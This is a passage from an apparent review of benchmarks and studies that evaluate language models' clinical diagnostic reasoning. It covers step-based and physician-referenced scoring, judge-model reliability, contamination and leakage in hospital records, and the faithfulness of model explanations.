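A verifier such as GLEAN evaluates one patient's work-up at a time, whereas a benchmark scores many models on the same cases in the same way so that researchers can compare them. Most medical benchmarks score only the final answer. A few also score the reasoning by comparing it with a published case report, with steps that physicians wrote, with how physicians changed their opinions as findings arrived, or with the evidence that a patient's doctors gathered.

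### Comparing a model's steps with a case report

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, built MedR-Bench from 1,453 published case reports, 957 about diagnosis and 496 about treatment. GPT-4o turned each report into a patient summary, a list of reasoning steps taken from the report's discussion, and the final diagnosis or treatment. GPT-4o also splits a tested model's reasoning into steps and scores it in three ways:

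efficiency = steps that add something new / all steps

factuality = new steps that agree with medical sources / new steps

completeness = steps in the report that the model also gives / steps in the report

Suppose a model writes five steps about the 81-year-old woman. It restates her symptoms, infers a lung problem from the crackles, takes the X-ray as a sign of pneumonia, claims that pneumonia always causes fever in older people, and repeats that the problem is in her lungs. Only the three middle steps add something new, so efficiency is 3/5. Of those three, the fever claim is false, so factuality is 2/3. If the reference also uses the clean urine test and the normal head scan to rule out other causes, the model has covered two of its four steps, so completeness is 2/4.

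Qiu and colleagues tested five models from late 2024 and early 2025. Given all of a patient's test results, the models made the right diagnosis in more than 80% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did best at 89.8%. Factuality ranged from 84.0% for Qwen-QwQ to 98.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Completeness was lower, mostly between 70% and 80%. Qwen-QwQ wrote the most padding (its efficiency was 71.2%) but also had the highest completeness of the open models, at 80.0%, which suggests that a model can raise its completeness by writing more.

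High factuality did not guarantee a good answer. In the treatment cases, most models had factuality above 95%, but the best precision for the recommended treatments was only 31%.

To score factuality in MedR-Bench, GPT-4o compares each step with web pages about medicine, not with the patient's record, so the score also doesn't measure grounding. For example, the statement that a temperature of 38.9 °C suggests an infection would agree with medical textbooks, even though the 81-year-old had no fever.

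### Comparing it with steps that physicians wrote

MedThink-Bench scores models against physicians' reasoning instead of a summary by GPT-4o. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, chose 500 difficult questions from ten public datasets. Two physicians wrote out the reasoning steps needed to answer each question, and a third settled disagreements. A model's score is the share of those steps that appear in its explanation.

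One question concerns a 62-year-old who develops a fever, a cough and a new shadow on the chest X-ray after a week in hospital. The physicians listed three steps: the findings suggest a bacterial infection, the timing suggests that the patient caught pneumonia in hospital, and the usual cause in such patients is *Staphylococcus aureus*. Llama-3.3-70B gave the first two steps but chose a different bacterium, so it scored 2/3 for reasoning but got the answer wrong. It also called a white cell count of 8,900 slightly elevated, although that is normal. This error did not lower its reasoning score, because the score counts only the expected steps.

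The models ranked very differently on reasoning and accuracy. MedGemma-27B had the highest reasoning score of the 12 models (0.76 from the medical experts) but answered only 38% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, at 69%, but a lower reasoning score. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models may reason partly correctly but reach a wrong answer, reach a right answer through flawed reasoning, or have seen the answers in training. Another possible reason is that OpenAI does not show o3's full reasoning text, so the judges could score only what appeared in its reply.

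### Changing an opinion as findings arrive

In the Script Concordance Test, which medical schools use, candidates judge how much a new finding should change their opinion of a hypothesis. A question about an 81-year-old patient might give pneumonia as the hypothesis and then add that the chest X-ray is clear. The candidate answers on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), and the examiners compare the answer with those of experienced physicians.

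According to Jiang and colleagues, McCoy and colleagues tested language models on 750 such questions from ten datasets. Even models trained to reason scored much lower on these than on ordinary multiple-choice exams. They chose −2 and +2 too often and rarely answered 0, as if nearly every finding were decisive.

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied the format to real emergency patients. Its dataset contains 25,174 notes on 3,437 patients at a large academic hospital. Physicians used these notes to write 194 cases with 787 questions, in which each new finding can change the likelihood of three to five competing diagnoses. Two emergency physicians answered the questions independently, and a third resolved their disagreements.

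The main score is a weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement counts in proportion to its size. Answering +1 when the physicians chose +2 counts as 0.25, and answering −2 counts as 1. If a model's average disagreement were 0.10 and the average expected by chance were 0.25, kappa would be 0.6.

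The two physicians gave exactly the same answer only 52.6% of the time, so a model's answer may differ from the reference and still be one a competent physician would give. Mehandru and colleagues expect a good model to agree with physicians at least as well as physicians agree with each other.

The benchmark also includes ordinary decisions based on the same hospital's notes. DeepSeek-R1 chose the recorded urgency level for 61.4% of patients and the exact diagnosis code for 29.6%. The second figure is low partly because a neighbouring code counts as wrong even when it describes nearly the same disease.

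### Tracing findings to their source

*DiagTrace*, from November 2026, scores how a model gathers evidence. It contains 510 published case reports, which GPT-4.1 mini broke into 5,911 documented events, such as a scan result or a response to treatment. The tested model receives each case's opening summary and final diagnosis, then has up to 15 turns to ask for the findings that led to that diagnosis. A second model holds the list of events and returns at most one event per request.

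Because the model already knows the diagnosis, the test separates gathering evidence from working out the disease. One score is the share of documented events that the model recovers. Another measures order. If a report goes from history to examination, scan and biopsy, and a model asks for history, biopsy and scan, the longest sequence in the right order has two items out of four. (The actual score also gives more weight to some kinds of evidence, such as pathology.)

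The developers compared four models on 225 cases. On 16 of them, they also tried a fixed list of questions that ignored the patient entirely:

| Model | Events recovered | Evidence types recovered in order | Gain in events over the fixed list | Judge's rating for factuality, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58% | 47% | 2 points | 4.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 51% | 10 points | 4.82 |
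| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 50% | 16 points | 4.75 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 66% | 56% | 21 points | 4.85 |

Only the gains for Gemini and Kimi were clearly larger than chance would produce. A model can therefore recover many of the documented findings by asking questions that would suit almost any patient, so its score is weak evidence of whether it adapted to the particular patient. None of the four models was a leading one in November 2026.

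The order scores are less reliable than the others. Articles do not always present events in the order they happened, and human reviewers found discrepancies in the order of events in both cases they checked from start to finish.

### Labelling what each finding is for

*EviDx* (Zeng, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to label each important finding in 2,660 published cases with the reason it matters. An inclusion finding supports the diagnosis, an exclusion finding counts against an alternative, and a differentiation finding helps separate similar diseases. GPT-5.2 had to copy each finding word for word from the case, which makes invented evidence easy to detect.

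In one case, the patient had a Meckel diverticulum, a pouch in the small bowel that can bleed. The pouch seen on examination and the anaemia were inclusion findings. A scan for the condition was negative, and GPT-5.2 labelled this result as differentiation because the scan misses some cases in adults. A checklist that scored only whether the scan was mentioned would give the same credit to a model that wrongly treated the negative result as decisive.

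Three physicians reviewed 515 findings that GPT-5.2 had chosen from 100 cases. By majority vote, they considered 98.4% relevant and useful, and they found no case missing major evidence. But GPT-5.2 had the correct diagnosis when it chose the findings, so the labels reflect what mattered in hindsight.

Zeng and colleagues score separately whether a model retrieved the evidence and whether it used the evidence in its final reasoning. They compared models given the whole case with the same models inside EviDx, an agent system that must request each part of the record. On 100 cases from *JAMA*, Llama-3.1-8B's multiple-choice accuracy rose from 17% to 31% with EviDx, while its score for using evidence fell from 63.8% to 15.1%. Zeng and colleagues explain that a model given the whole case often copies passages into its answer, and the score counts these as evidence used.

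To prevent early stopping, EviDx also lets an agent finish only when its stated probabilities favour a few diagnoses strongly enough and it has opened enough sections of the record. In the Meckel case, a small model tried to stop after the negative scan, with about a third of the sections opened. The rule made it continue, and it then reached the right diagnosis. Across all the tests, however, the rule's separate effect on accuracy was usually too small to distinguish from chance.

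### Turning the reasoning into a graph

In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, Patel (2026) asked whether a model reasons similarly about similar patients, as experienced physicians are thought to do. Patel gave five models 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* under three prompts, producing 750 written explanations. GPT-5.4 converted each explanation into a graph. The nodes are findings, diagnoses and other elements, and the links show, for example, that a finding supports one diagnosis or counts against another.

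The similarity score runs from 0 to 1. Two models' graphs for the same case had an average similarity of 0.488 when both diagnoses were right and 0.484 when both were wrong. A single model's graphs were also hardly more alike for patients with similar diseases than for patients with unrelated diseases (0.475 versus 0.472).

Patel concludes that accuracy and reasoning structure are separate qualities, but the paper's own checks suggest that much of the result simply reflects how little the score measures medical content. About 89% of the score's value came from the general shape of the graphs, and most of the rest came from counting it as a perfect match when both graphs lacked a certain type of node. Shared findings and diagnoses contributed about 0.3%. When Patel shuffled the labels at random, similarity was still 0.466.

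When only content was measured, the overlap was 0.0021 for similar cases and 0.0006 for dissimilar ones, a consistent but tiny difference. Two extractions of the same explanation by the same model overlapped by only 0.43, and extractions by two different models by 0.125. Most of the apparent disagreement may therefore come from wording, as in the lists of cited concepts that Bolla and colleagues compared. Patel acknowledges that the study cannot rule out a hidden consistency and that it lacks a comparison with physicians, whose graphs might look just as varied.

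The graphs were more informative about individual explanations. A prompt that told the models to test each diagnosis and defend or revise it produced 33% more analysis of findings that separate one disease from another, but it did not make the reasoning more consistent from case to case.

### Language models as judges

Scoring a set of MedThink-Bench explanations took medical experts about 62 hours on average, while a language model needed about five. This is why most of these benchmarks, like the test of VeriDx on 188 lung cases, rely on a model as judge. Zhou and colleagues compared such judges with the experts:

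| Who scored the reasoning | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model | Correlation with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | 0.45 | 0.76 | |
| GPT-4o-mini, given the physicians' steps | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini, without those steps | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.01 to 0.27 |

Without a reference, the judge had to determine which steps a question required, and it found nearly all of them in every explanation. The ratings in *DiagTrace* have the same weakness. One of the four models served as the judge, and it rated all four between 4.75 and 4.85 for factuality.

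Giving a weak judge model a reference does not make its scores reliable. When Zhou and colleagues had ten models score the same explanations, the seven larger models gave average scores between 0.52 and 0.55. The three smallest gave averages between 0.70 and 0.89, probably because they gave credit for steps that were missing from the explanations. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also warns that results on clinical benchmarks depend on the choice of judge.

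Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose experts consider 95 of 100 reasoning steps sound. A judge that approves every step agrees with the experts 95% of the time but has a kappa of 0, because it detected no errors. Jiang and colleagues cite an audit of 21 judge models by Norman and colleagues, in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa.

In checks on MedR-Bench, human reviewers agreed with 99% of GPT-4o's factuality decisions in a sample of 100. Most steps are sound, so the sample probably contained only a few false ones. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many false steps GPT-4o would miss. Agreement was lower, at 90%, on whether a step from the report appeared in the model's reasoning.

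Kappa can understate agreement when errors are rare. In the human check of *DiagTrace*, one reviewer found all 52 sampled events supported by the articles and the other found 50 supported. They agreed on 96% of the events, but kappa for this yes-or-no question is 0 because the first reviewer never answered "no". The published kappa of 0.874 uses labels with more levels. A benchmark should therefore report percent agreement, kappa and the number of real errors in the sample.

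Simpler questions help judge models agree. Jiang and colleagues cite a study in which replacing broad ratings with yes-or-no items raised raw agreement between the models by 0.45. Physicians have similar difficulty with broad ratings. An early scale for scoring the reasoning in medical students' and doctors' notes had only moderate reliability, between 0.53 and 0.64, but a revised version reached 0.84.

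### Flawed references, leaked cases and other sound routes

Even a perfect judge can only compare a model's reasoning with the reference. The discussion section of a case report is written after the diagnosis is known, and it may leave out mistaken lines of reasoning. In MedR-Bench, GPT-4o's summary can introduce further errors. The word-for-word quotations in EviDx prevent invented findings, but a model still decided which findings mattered.

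Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, can raise reasoning scores as well as accuracy. For MedR-Bench, Qiu and colleagues used only reports published after July 2024, because the latest known training cut-off among their models was June 2024. Newer models may have been trained on those reports, and *Medmarks* (2026), a later collection of medical tests, still includes MedR-Bench. Such models could reproduce the published discussion and receive a high completeness score. MedThink-Bench is safer in this respect because physicians wrote new reasoning steps for its questions, although the questions themselves were already public.

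Two physicians can also reason soundly to the same diagnosis in different ways. One might rule out a urinary infection in the 81-year-old before considering her lungs, while another might go straight from the crackles to the X-ray. A completeness score based on the first physician's notes would penalise the second. Scores for order can also penalise a model that asks for the same tests in a different but reasonable sequence.

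Some benchmarks try to allow for more than one valid route to a diagnosis. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scores whether the answer is correct and gives credit even if the model used different tools from those in the reference. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) would accept any medically valid route that covers the same essential decisions. Physicians would still have to specify those decisions for each case, and nobody has yet tested how consistently they would apply the rubric.

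Counting steps equally can also hide a model's failures on the most important ones. Ismail and colleagues, whose work the Jiang review describes, wrote 184 criteria for five difficult scenarios and weighted them by importance. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-risk criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential for safety. An unweighted average would obscure most of that difference. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose capping the total score when a model misses something critical, however many minor points it covers.

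### What existing rubrics cover

In their October 2026 review, Jiang and colleagues divide clinical reasoning into six parts and examine which tools measure each. Existing tools cover summarising the patient's problem and weighing possible diagnoses fairly well, while faithfulness is the least covered of the six. The TIMER-Eval benchmark tests whether models respect the order of events in long records, but not whether they recognise that a later note replaces an earlier one. There are tests of counterfactual cases and of uncertainty, but none for explanations based on a series of hospital notes.

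The review by Jiang and colleagues identified only one clinical study of faithfulness that removes information to test its causal effect, the redaction experiment by Afolabi and colleagues. That count is too low. McMillan and colleagues had already published an experiment in 2025 that altered concepts in medical questions and compared the effects with the models' explanations. Bolla and colleagues removed cited concepts in 2026, and Xu and colleagues edited the chain of thought. Liao and colleagues also removed findings, but they did not compare the results with an explanation, so leaving out their study is easier to defend. Jiang and colleagues describe their search as selective and did not keep a full log, which may explain the omissions.

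Redacting steps lowered the accuracy of all three models, although the review also repeats the claim that it improved answers about as often as it harmed them.

A narrower version of the review's claim is correct. The experiments by Afolabi, Bolla, McMillan and Xu all used examination-style questions, and none combined a causal test with a scored, free-text explanation of a patient's records over time.

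### Why a well-argued answer may not be a faithful one

A model that copied the diagnosis "pneumonia" from the nurse's note can write the same explanation as one that relied on the crackles and the X-ray. A score based only on that text will be the same for both models, even with an expert judge and a good reference. Jiang and colleagues accept this limit in their proposed rubric, which scores what they call "expressed" reasoning.

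A high score is still useful. If the benchmark checks claims against the patient's record, a high score shows that the model's arguments are grounded in that record. A physician can also examine a complete argument more easily than a bare answer. But a general tendency to produce good arguments does not show which findings the model used for a particular patient.

Script Concordance questions come closer to testing faithfulness because they add a finding, but they record only the model's own statement of how far its opinion should move. Mehandru and colleagues also check whether those statements match how the model reranks the diagnoses, which can expose a contradiction. But a model could pass this check and still have taken its first diagnosis from the nurse's note.

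Determining what influenced a model's answer requires an experiment, because the model's own account can be wrong. The review by Jiang and colleagues cites work by Zeng and colleagues in which models often wrongly predicted how a change to the prompt would affect their answers. The review recommends pairing a rubric with a separate experiment that alters the evidence, for example by deleting the nurse's note and running the model many times.

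## Tests on retrospective hospital records

Most benchmark cases come from journals and examinations, and their writers have already picked out the findings that matter. A retrospective record holds whatever the staff wrote down while treating the patient, including normal results, repeated notes and guesses that turned out to be wrong. This makes it a harder test of whether a model can ground a diagnosis in real findings. The record also contains the diagnosis, often in several places, so researchers have to decide what to hide from the model.

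### How a stored admission becomes a test

Suppose the 81-year-old woman recovered and went home after a week. To turn her stay into a test, researchers pick a moment, such as her transfer from the emergency department to a ward, and delete everything dated later. They also delete any mention of the diagnosis from the remaining notes. The model then receives either all the remaining material at once or only her opening history, and in the second case it must request each further result. Researchers score its answer against the diagnosis in her discharge papers.

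Hospital records often reveal part of the diagnosis to the model being tested, a problem researchers call leakage. Some tests take the patient's history from the discharge summary, whose author already knew the diagnosis. If a woman had pneumonia, that author might put her rapid breathing in the first line and leave out her new sleeping pill because it turned out not to matter. Even with the word "pneumonia" deleted, the choice of facts would point to it. *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance* describes processing hospital notes to keep the final diagnosis from leaking, but warns that details in the summaries could still make it obvious.

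The discharge diagnosis can also be an unfair standard. If it depends on a blood culture that turned positive two days after the cut-off, a model could match it only by guessing, and a model that did not guess would receive no credit.

### From Llama 2 to current models

In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) used the records of 2,400 patients in the MIMIC-IV database who had arrived with abdominal pain and had appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis or pancreatitis. The database's rules at the time barred researchers from sending records to companies such as OpenAI, so the team tested the open model Llama 2 and several models derived from it. Each model started with the patient's history and requested examination findings, laboratory results and scan reports until it gave a diagnosis.

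When the models received all the information for 80 of the patients, they scored 16 to 25 percentage points below four hospital doctors, who were right about nine times in ten. Across the full set of patients, three of the models were 11 to 13 percentage points less accurate when they had to request the information themselves.

The researchers tested a basic skill by printing the normal range beside each laboratory result and asking whether the result was low, normal or high. Llama 2 Chat recognised only 26.5% of the low results. A model with this weakness could quote a patient's results accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Changing the wording of the request from "final diagnosis" to "main diagnosis" also lowered one model's accuracy on cholecystitis by 10.6 percentage points.

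The models did best on appendicitis, scoring 75% to 82%. In 83% of those patients, the radiologist's report directly described an appendix that was enlarged, dilated or full of fluid, so a model could often succeed by finding that description.

Newer systems have largely overcome the low accuracy. Decision2Care and MIRA-v2 scored between 86% and 92% on MIMIC-IV admissions, although with different patients and a longer list of diseases. The older Meditron, a medical version of Llama 2, diagnosed most cholecystitis patients with only gallstones and did not mention inflammation. The same omission still accounts for most of Decision2Care's errors on that disease.

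### Second opinions at three points in an emergency visit

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced physicians on 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. An earlier version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), explains the set-up. The researchers chose patients at random from a two-week period, all of them admitted to a medical ward or intensive care. They cut each record at three points and asked for a differential diagnosis at each.

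Two other physicians read each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on the true diagnosis. They then graded the lists from 0 to 5. The percentages below are the share of lists that scored 4 or 5, meaning they contained the right diagnosis or something very close.

| Point in the visit | What the record added | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Age, sex, main complaint, vital signs, and the nurse's note and presumptive diagnosis | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
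| Emergency physician | History, examination, test results and the physician's reasoning | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | The admitting team's history, examination, assessment and plan | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The triage result is the most informative. With little information about each patient, o1 succeeded for 51 of the 76, and the two physicians succeeded for 42 and 38. At admission, o1 succeeded for only two more patients than the better physician, and the differences were not significant.

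By then, the record contained the treating doctors' assessments, so a list could score well by matching them. The two physicians read the same notes, so the comparison is fair. But the 81.6% does not measure how often o1 would have reached the diagnosis from the findings alone. Even at triage, the record included the nurse's presumptive diagnosis, like the "pneumonia?" in the invented case. The researchers did not report removing it to see whether o1's answers changed.

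To blind the graders, a program reduced every answer to a plain list of at most five diseases. When asked whether a person or a model had written each list, the graders answered "can't tell" for 84% and 94% of the lists. They gave the same grade only 54% of the time (a kappa of 0.51) and settled their differences by discussion.

The program used for blinding also removed the reasons, so the emergency experiment did not test explanations. Brodeur and colleagues scored written reasoning in a separate experiment on 20 virtual patients from a teaching course, where an early version of o1 earned full marks on 78 of 80 responses and attending physicians on 28 of 80. The emergency results are evidence of o1's accuracy on real notes, but they do not show whether its reasons were grounded in those notes.

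In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out that the paper does not analyse where the model fails. The model's errors could be concentrated among older patients or those with unusual symptoms, but with 25 misses at triage, the study was probably too small to detect such a pattern.

### MIRA and its simulated patient

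In *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) tested MIRA, an agent they built on GPT-4o, on 574 MIMIC-IV admissions covering eight diseases, including pneumonia, pulmonary embolism and pancreatic cancer. MIRA, the predecessor of the agent that Bao and colleagues compared with Decision2Care, has to choose which tests to request, whereas the physicians in the Boston study could not request any more tests.

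MIRA works inside a simulated hospital record system. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, it can choose from more than 85,000 options across eleven tools for tasks such as ordering scans and writing prescriptions. A second model plays the patient and answers questions using the documented history. When MIRA orders a test, it receives the real patient's result, or "N/A" if the patient did not have that test.

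The simulated patient could have spoiled the test by revealing the diagnosis. The developers checked all 933 of its conversations with MIRA and two groups of physicians and found that it never did. All 880 attempts to trick it also failed. When they rephrased 622 questions, its answers kept the same content 99.4% of the time. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* later adapted the design for models that run on local computers, again restricting the patient to facts from the case.

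Ten physicians worked through the same 311 cases in two groups, using the same simulated patient and tools. The first group had four trainees and two specialists. After reviewers objected that this group was too inexperienced, the developers added a second group of four board-certified physicians. They report that MIRA matched the board-certified group and did better on several measures.

MIRA requested 51% of the blood tests in the records, while the two groups of physicians requested 28% and 35%. Some of its advantage may therefore come from having more results. One reviewer remarked that greater accuracy achieved only by ordering more tests would just reflect higher spending. The developers replied that the extra orders were for blood tests, not scans, which cost more and can do more harm.

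In an early comparison of prescriptions, the wording of the records distorted the scores. In the first manuscript, MIRA received credit for 94.6% of the medicines that patients took at home, and the physicians for 5.1%. Many physicians had written "continue home medications", which is normal practice, but the scoring program counted this as no match. The developers later gave full credit for the phrase. MIRA still did better, and the revised margin was a better measure of clinical decisions because it depended less on how physicians worded their orders.

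### What the reviewers of MIRA objected to

*Nature* published the reviewers' reports and the developers' replies. Several objections apply to most tests on stored records.

Reviewers suspected that the developers had chosen unusually clear cases. The developers answered that they had excluded only 26 of the 600 records they read by hand, all because of missing data. For example, some pneumonia patients had brought X-rays from elsewhere that never entered the database. But the developers had earlier left out patients whom the hospital admitted under a completely different working diagnosis, and that exclusion probably matters more. Those patients, whose first physician was wrong, would show whether an agent can avoid premature closure when the notes point to the wrong disease.

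Another objection concerned tests that nobody had performed. The developers defended the "N/A" reply as safer than inventing a result, as MAI-DxO's gatekeeper does, because an invented result might contradict the patient's other illnesses or medicines. They compared the missing result to one that is unavailable because a laboratory machine is broken. The comparison is only partly right, because a machine breaks for reasons unrelated to the patient, while a stored record has results only for tests that the treating physicians thought worth doing. For example, a report from a CT scan of the lung arteries indicates that somebody suspected a clot.

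A reviewer also questioned the use of discharge diagnoses as the correct answers, because they can depend on information that was not available in the emergency department. The developers agreed that billing can influence discharge codes and said they had therefore also considered the emergency diagnosis. They then had a physician review 90 cases using only the early data, and the physician agreed with every recorded diagnosis. This supports the recorded diagnoses in those cases, but it does not show how reliable discharge diagnoses are in general, because the developers had already screened the cases for enough early evidence to support the diagnosis.

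The record may not always be the only right answer. Even when "continue home medications" was counted as correct, the board-certified physicians departed from the recorded prescriptions in 11.5% of decisions. A reviewer suggested that either several choices were acceptable or the simulation had given the physicians too little information.

The developers were least able to answer an objection about the simulated patient's history, which came from discharge summaries. These summaries are orderly accounts written after the event. A reviewer called the simulated patient a "perfect historian" who describes symptoms more clearly than a sick person would. The leakage checks do not address this objection, because they show only that the simulated patient never named the disease, and an orderly history can point to the disease without naming it.

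MIMIC-IV has also been public for years, so GPT-4o may have seen parts of it in training. The developers listed this as a limitation at a reviewer's request.

### Whether the early record supports the recorded diagnosis

In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often a recorded diagnosis cannot be inferred from the evidence available at admission. They took 154,834 emergency visits from MIMIC-IV, cut off each record at admission, and used the diagnoses from the emergency visit instead of those from discharge. A language model then compared each of the 242,729 diagnoses with the evidence that remained.

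It judged that a specific finding, such as a scan or a vital sign, fully supported 32.7% of the diagnoses. Another 37.0% had only indirect support, such as a medicine that the patient took at home. The remaining 30.4% had no support. A benchmark that scored models against every recorded diagnosis would therefore give them credit for many lucky guesses. Li and colleagues base their main scores on the fully supported diagnoses alone.

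The 30.4% probably overstates how often physicians lacked evidence. Laboratory results appear in only 16% of the cut records, because the database usually dates them at or after admission. Emergency departments routinely test the blood of patients they admit, so the physicians may have known results that the cut removed. Conversely, some models may have read a report that no physician had yet seen, because the researchers filtered by the time of a test and not by when its result reached the record. The median delay was 1.2 hours for laboratory results and 1.8 hours for radiology reports.

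EarlyDx also separates diagnoses that a model can copy from those it has to infer. About 43% of the fully supported diagnoses appear word for word in the record. Models without special training found 37% to 65% of these, but only 3% to 31% of the others. So when models appear to diagnose from real notes, they are often retrieving a diagnosis already written there. A copied diagnosis can be grounded in the record, but it adds nothing to the judgement of whoever wrote it.

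Li and colleagues improved the results by training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on these records. It found 56% of the diagnoses that required inference, and its F1 score was 0.51, compared with 0.40 for the best untrained model. When they removed everything except the patient's demographic details and main complaint, the score fell by a third, to 0.34. The trained model could therefore cite an electrocardiogram in support of a diagnosis that it would have given from those details alone.

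The way the small model was trained to explain its diagnoses makes this more likely. Its training data included a rationale for each case, which another language model had written after being given the correct diagnosis. The small model therefore learned from explanations that worked backward from the answer to the evidence.

### Why good reasoning scores follow correct diagnoses

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* used 539 admissions to Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital, a busy public hospital in Johannesburg. Staff copied the clinical notes without editing them, and the models also received scans and laboratory results. Pairs of specialists reviewed 300 of the cases and wrote their diagnosis and reasoning. A jury of three language models then compared the answers of ten models with what the specialists had written.

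All ten models scored higher on average than the diagnoses the hospital's doctors recorded on the ward. The models had the advantage of a record that researchers assembled afterwards, while the doctors worked under ordinary ward conditions. The study also excluded patients who lacked an essential test, such as anyone with suspected pneumonia but no chest X-ray, so the cases were less messy than the hospital's usual ones.

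The specialists also made mistakes. The researchers took 20 cases where the models and the specialists disagreed most and gave both diagnoses to panels of more senior specialists, who tended to favour the models' diagnoses.

A model that only matched patterns could also produce the 0.85 correlation between diagnosis and reasoning scores, which the researchers take as evidence against pattern matching. Suppose such a model guesses the disease from one familiar phrase in each of 100 records, then justifies its guess with the usual textbook reasons, using whatever findings in the record fit. It guesses right 70 times. In 66 of those cases, its reasons overlap with the specialists' reasons and earn a high score, because both support the same disease. In 28 of the 30 cases it gets wrong, its reasons support a different disease and earn a low score. The correlation between right answers and high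 reasoning scores is then 0.86, even though the reasoning never influenced an answer.

The same correlation would arise if the reasons had determined the answer, so it doesn't establish which came first. The jury may also have strengthened the correlation, since the same three models gave both scores and could see whether the diagnosis matched.

### Checking 70,246 citations, then testing their influence

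*Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's citations were real and whether they influenced its answers. The study developed Cedar, which predicts outcomes but does not diagnose. It reads the first 18 months of a young diabetes patient's record at Texas Children's Hospital and estimates the risk of problems such as high blood pressure at 24 months. With each prediction, it returns a table of the values it relied on and the visit each came from.

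A program compared every cited value with the patient's chart and found that only 4 of 70,246 did not match. This shows that a system can cite real records with almost no invention. The fixed table makes checking easier, because a program can look up a blood sugar value from a named visit far more easily than it can verify a sentence about a patient's breathing. Palacios and colleagues describe the result as a check on transcription, not on clinical judgement.

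To test whether the cited values had influenced the predictions, the researchers hid them and repeated 110 predictions. Hiding the most important citation changed the predicted probability by 0.11 on average, and hiding the top ten changed it by 0.32. Hiding ten random values changed it by only 0.065. The cited values therefore influenced the predictions much more than other values in the same record did. Hiding them cumulatively reduced the problem of redundant evidence.

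The researchers also ran the reverse test, keeping only the cited values. The predictions stayed almost the same, so Cedar had probably not left out anything decisive. Few of the medical experiments on faithfulness look for omissions this way. The result would be more convincing with more patients, since the researchers tested at most ten for each outcome.

An explanation that does well on both checks may still not help a reader spot a mistake. Two specialists read Cedar's citations and reasoning for 63 cases without seeing its prediction, and they reached the same prediction about nine times in ten. Cedar had got 31 of the cases wrong. In 29 of those, at least one specialist made the same wrong prediction, and in 24 both did. The specialists might have done better with the full chart, because Cedar had chosen everything they saw.

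Most of these errors occurred because Cedar tended to predict that a patient's latest state would continue, and it did so about as often when the state was about to change as when it was not. In a separate test, a model given only the past measurements and diagnoses that define each outcome ranked patients nearly as well as Cedar did (an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.81). A long table of accurate citations can therefore make a prediction appear to draw on a wider range of evidence than it does.

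### Findings that nobody recorded

A model can cite only what somebody wrote down. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Adam Rodman, a senior author of the Boston study, told Narang that when he talks to patients he can "hear the hesitation in their voices". If the 81-year-old's daughter had hesitated before saying that nobody at home was ill, a physician might have asked again, but the written words "no illness in the household" would give a model no reason to.

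Rodman also notes that the models are good at combining information physicians have already gathered. A test on records gives the model credit for work that physicians did. The crackles are in the woman's record because a physician listened to her chest and recognised the sound. If the physician had missed them, the record would have shown a normal chest examination, and an explanation citing it would have been grounded in the record but wrong about the patient.

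MIMIC-IV also lacks full notes for patients who went home from the emergency department, so MIRA's developers wrote 80 cases to test whether it could tell which patients needed admission. It discharged none of the patients who needed admission, but as with the hospital records, it was given findings that someone had already prepared.

Researchers also cannot learn from a stored hospital record how a different diagnosis would have affected the patient. The woman in the example received antibiotics and recovered. If a model reads her record and suggests a urinary infection, researchers can mark the answer wrong, but they cannot tell whether her physician would have followed the suggestion or whether another antibiotic would have cured her anyway.

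## What goes wrong when researchers read the errors

An accuracy score shows how many diagnoses were wrong but not where each one went wrong. To find that out, researchers read the failed cases and sort them by type. A model may never request a crucial result, or it may have the result and ignore it. It may invent a finding, drop an alternative too early, or leave out something the patient's safety depends on. Some of these failures are much easier than others to spot from the written reasoning alone.

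### Evidence the model never requested

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult invented cases, nearly all of them blood cancers. Each case had three rounds: the first visit, the first days on the ward, and a final work-up in which genetic results and the treatment history became available. A model could request one item of information per turn until it chose to give a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

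The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third. Their requests fell from an average of 7.5 in the first round to 1.8 in the last. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68% overall, and the average was 56%. Models that obtained more of the information scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Part of this correlation results from the test's design, because the correct answers in the third round include genetic details that a model could learn only by asking.

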